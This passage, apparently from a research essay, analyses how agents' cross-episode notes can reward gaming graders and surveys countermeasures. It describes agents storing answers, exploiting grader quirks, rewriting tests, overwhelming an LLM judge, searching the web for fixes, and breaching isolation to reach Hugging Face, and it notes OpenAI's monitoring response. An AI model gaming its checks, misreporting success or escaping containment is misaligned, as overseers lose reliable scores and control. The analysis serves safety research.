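If nothing carries over between episodes, no note can affect a later score, but agents also lose their skill notes. The agent that spent forty minutes repairing a Windows path would have to find the solution again. A developer who only wants to compare versions can keep the notes and use context swapping, so that no version benefits from its own notes.

Isolation is also hard to maintain. OpenAI had intended its agents to work alone, but after their message board was cleared, they started new ones as soon as testing resumed. The company is now building more isolated virtual computers and network controls meant to prevent one breach from giving access to the internet or other internal systems. It also requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests.

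OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may overstate how well they would detect other incidents, because the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from this one.

Adams and colleagues had a similar problem with stored solutions. After they removed the later version history from the tasks, agents looked for the fixes on GitHub. The researchers tried blocking GitHub, but this interfered with installing software and running the grader, and kept agents from reading other projects' code for legitimate reasons. Agents then searched package registries and web archives instead, though not always successfully.

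### Using new test items

Fresh questions make stored answers and most test-specific workarounds useless, but have little effect on notes about the grader or on lowered standards.

In the earlier example, the skill note beats the stored answer when fewer than a third of the tasks repeat. But an agent can write both. If later scores have a weight of 0.6 and each note carries a penalty of 0.02, adding a stored answer to a skill note increases the total reward once about 8% of tasks repeat. Occasional repeats could therefore be enough to keep stored answers worthwhile.

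Developers have to write new tasks and check that they can be solved, which is expensive for large programming projects. The answers must also be unavailable elsewhere. Terminal-Bench 2.0, unlike SWE-Bench Pro, does not take its tasks directly from public projects, but Adams and colleagues still found agents searching the web for solutions. In one run, GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning website for a fast route through the computer game *Zork*.

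How new a task must be depends on what it is meant to test. On another Terminal-Bench task, the agent found a small graphics program that resembled the required one but was not a direct copy. Adams and colleagues point out that relating a problem to one already solved is an important engineering skill. A note about that program could therefore be a skill note even though it contains most of a solution to a similar task.

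### Changing the grader

A note about a quirk works only while later graders have that quirk. Suppose it fails under a share f of them. In the earlier example, the average score with the quirk note is then:

**0.40 + 0.42 × (1 − f)**

This falls below the skill note's 0.60 once f exceeds about 0.52, so a developer would have to change more than half of the later graders before the skill note earned more.

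Even then, agents might keep recording the quirk alongside the skill. The quirk adds 0.28 × (1 − f) to the score of an agent that already has the skill note. With a weight of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.02, the quirk is worth recording until f exceeds about 0.88. Agents could also note which quirk works with which grader, so the change helps most when they can't tell which grader will mark their work.

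Repairing a known quirk in a grader is simpler. In training experiments described in *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its messages with what looked like increasingly complex code. This overwhelmed the language model judging them, which then passed incorrect work. A general check on style stopped the exploit. This is good evidence for fixing a quirk once someone has found it, but it doesn't show that rotating graders would stop agents from recording quirks nobody has noticed.

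A better grader can also help without rotation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a model trained with a weak grader reached its best result on a separate medical benchmark at step 200, then lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With a stronger grader, the model kept improving until the end of training.

Several graders take more work to build and keep consistent than one. If different graders mark different versions of an agent, a change in score may come from the grader instead of the agent. Marking the same work with every grader avoids this problem but requires more grading.

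For programming tasks, developers can also limit agents' access to the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored honest performance. Read-only access would stop agents from following notes that recommend rewriting a failing test, but not notes that recommend workarounds that recognise the test's input.

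### Crediting notes on different tasks

A developer who wants to reward notes can measure their effect on tasks other than the one that produced them. *UMEM* (2026) tests each proposed memory on a group of similar questions and rewards the average improvement, in order to discard details that solve only the original question.

This should remove most of the reward for stored answers and workarounds. A note about a grader's quirks would still do well if the same grader marked the whole group, so the developer also has to change the grader. The group would also need tasks on which the remembered procedure is wrong, to catch a lowered standard. For notes about repairing tests, half of the cases could contain an outdated test and half a correct one.

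Trying each note on ten tasks takes ten extra runs, besides the runs without it. It also gives no reward to useful but narrow notes, such as instructions for one project's build script, when the tasks come from other projects. Using only tasks from that project avoids this, but those tasks are more likely to share the same tests and answers. *UMEM* uses similar questions as a compromise, but how different the questions should be depends on where the agent will use its notes.

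### Letting agents report impossible tasks

An agent that can't finish a task honestly has a reason to look for an exploit, and may then write it down. Giving the agent an accepted way to stop when it can't finish could reduce the number of new workarounds and lowered standards, but it would do less about notes already in the store.

Zhong and colleagues told agents to submit a particular phrase if they found an error in a task. Submitting it ended the attempt immediately. This greatly reduced cheating by GPT-5, and it reduced cheating by OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12% on problems with contradictory tests. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original problems fell only slightly.

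Ghosh's pilot gives weaker evidence from a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. The model reported failure in all 12 runs with the instruction "If the tests cannot all pass, say so". Without it, the model claimed to be done in 4 of 12 runs, though it mentioned the problem each time. Half of the runs without the instruction put the model under more pressure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction.

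OpenAI now plans to reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The difficulty is deciding how much a report should earn. Suppose a report earns b if the task really is impossible and nothing otherwise. An agent that thinks the task is impossible with probability q, and has a chance p of passing if it continues, gains by reporting when:

**b × q > p**

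If b is 0.5, q is 0.6 and p is 0.2, the agent should report, even though it has a one-in-five chance of success. A smaller b would prevent this but also discourage honest reports.

Grading these reports also requires knowing which tasks are impossible. Developers know this when they deliberately created the contradiction, but not when the only evidence is that no model has solved the task. If the grader accepted every report that a task is impossible, a note such as "Call hard tasks broken and collect half marks" would raise scores without making the tasks easier to do.

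A clear prohibition takes less effort. On 60 impossible tasks in Ghosh's main experiments, one sentence telling Sonnet 5.5 not to write special cases for the tests reduced its cheats from 22 to 1 without changing its success on ordinary tasks. Adams and colleagues got a smaller improvement from an instruction not to copy solutions. Neither experiment gave agents notes, and Liang and colleagues' results suggest that an agent's own notes can weaken such instructions.

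### What happens to the useful lessons

The surest way to stop cross-episode credit from rewarding score-only notes is to set w, the weight on later scores, to zero, but this also removes the reward for useful lessons. In the earlier example, with w at 0.6, an agent gains by writing down both the skill and the quirk, so the later instance scores 88% but truly succeeds at only 60% of its tasks. With w at zero, neither note is worth the effort, and both figures fall to 40%. The change removes 28 points of false success and 20 points of real success.

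Some of the real success might survive without a reward for notes. Liang and colleagues' agents wrote useful repair notes with only a prompt reminding them to keep notes. But training can improve on what agents write by default. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) trained one model to write notes for a fixed reader that had to extract information from documents. The notes helped six readers from four model families. For example, Phi-4-14B's score for grouping mentions of the same thing rose from 38.3 to 46.6.

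That comparison is with readers that had no notes at all, so it exaggerates what would be lost without the training reward. The trained writer did better than its untrained version in some settings on a separate test of reading long texts, which is more direct evidence that the writer learned something useful from the reward.

### Approval in place of later scores

A developer can instead have a reviewer read each note and reward the writer based on how useful the reviewer expects the note to be. *MONA* (2025) proposes this approach for training in general. The agent receives its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much its action improves future prospects. Later outcomes don't affect this reward, so the agent has no incentive to pursue a long-term strategy that the overseer doesn't understand or approve of.

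For notes, the reviewer's estimate A would replace the later score in the writer's return:

**G = S₁ − c + w × A**

A useful lesson can still earn a reward, but a quirk note earns one only if it looks useful. Raising the later score by 42 points instead of 20 therefore no longer gives the quirk note an advantage.

The weakness is that a reviewer may mistake a quirk note for good advice. Suppose this happens in a share m of cases, and the reviewer values any note that seems useful at 0.20. If w is 0.6 and writing the note reduces the agent's reward by 0.02, the agent gains on average from writing it when m is greater than one in six. A reviewer who doesn't know how the judge works could therefore keep rewarding advice about a "Verification" heading. The agent could also learn to write notes that impress the reviewer without being useful. *MONA* accepts that some reward hacking within a single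 step may remain, but argues that it is easier to deal with than hacking spread over many steps.

Showing the reviewer how well earlier notes worked might improve its estimates, but it also restores some of the original incentive. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) warns that the method may become more like ordinary reinforcement learning as approval depends more on results. If the reviewer learns that notes about headings lead to high scores and starts approving them, the writer is again rewarded for passing on the quirk.

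*TRUSTMEM* (2026) combines the two kinds of reward. A model that maintains a memory earns points when later answers are correct and when each change to the memory is specific and trustworthy. Checking the changes could filter out some bad notes, but the model could still earn both rewards for an entry that passes the checks and exploits the answer grader.

A reviewer could instead see results from the four-way test on a sample of notes. Approval would then depend on outcomes again, but the reviewer could ignore any gain that appears only under the original grader. The reviewer would still approve notes that exploit a quirk both graders share.
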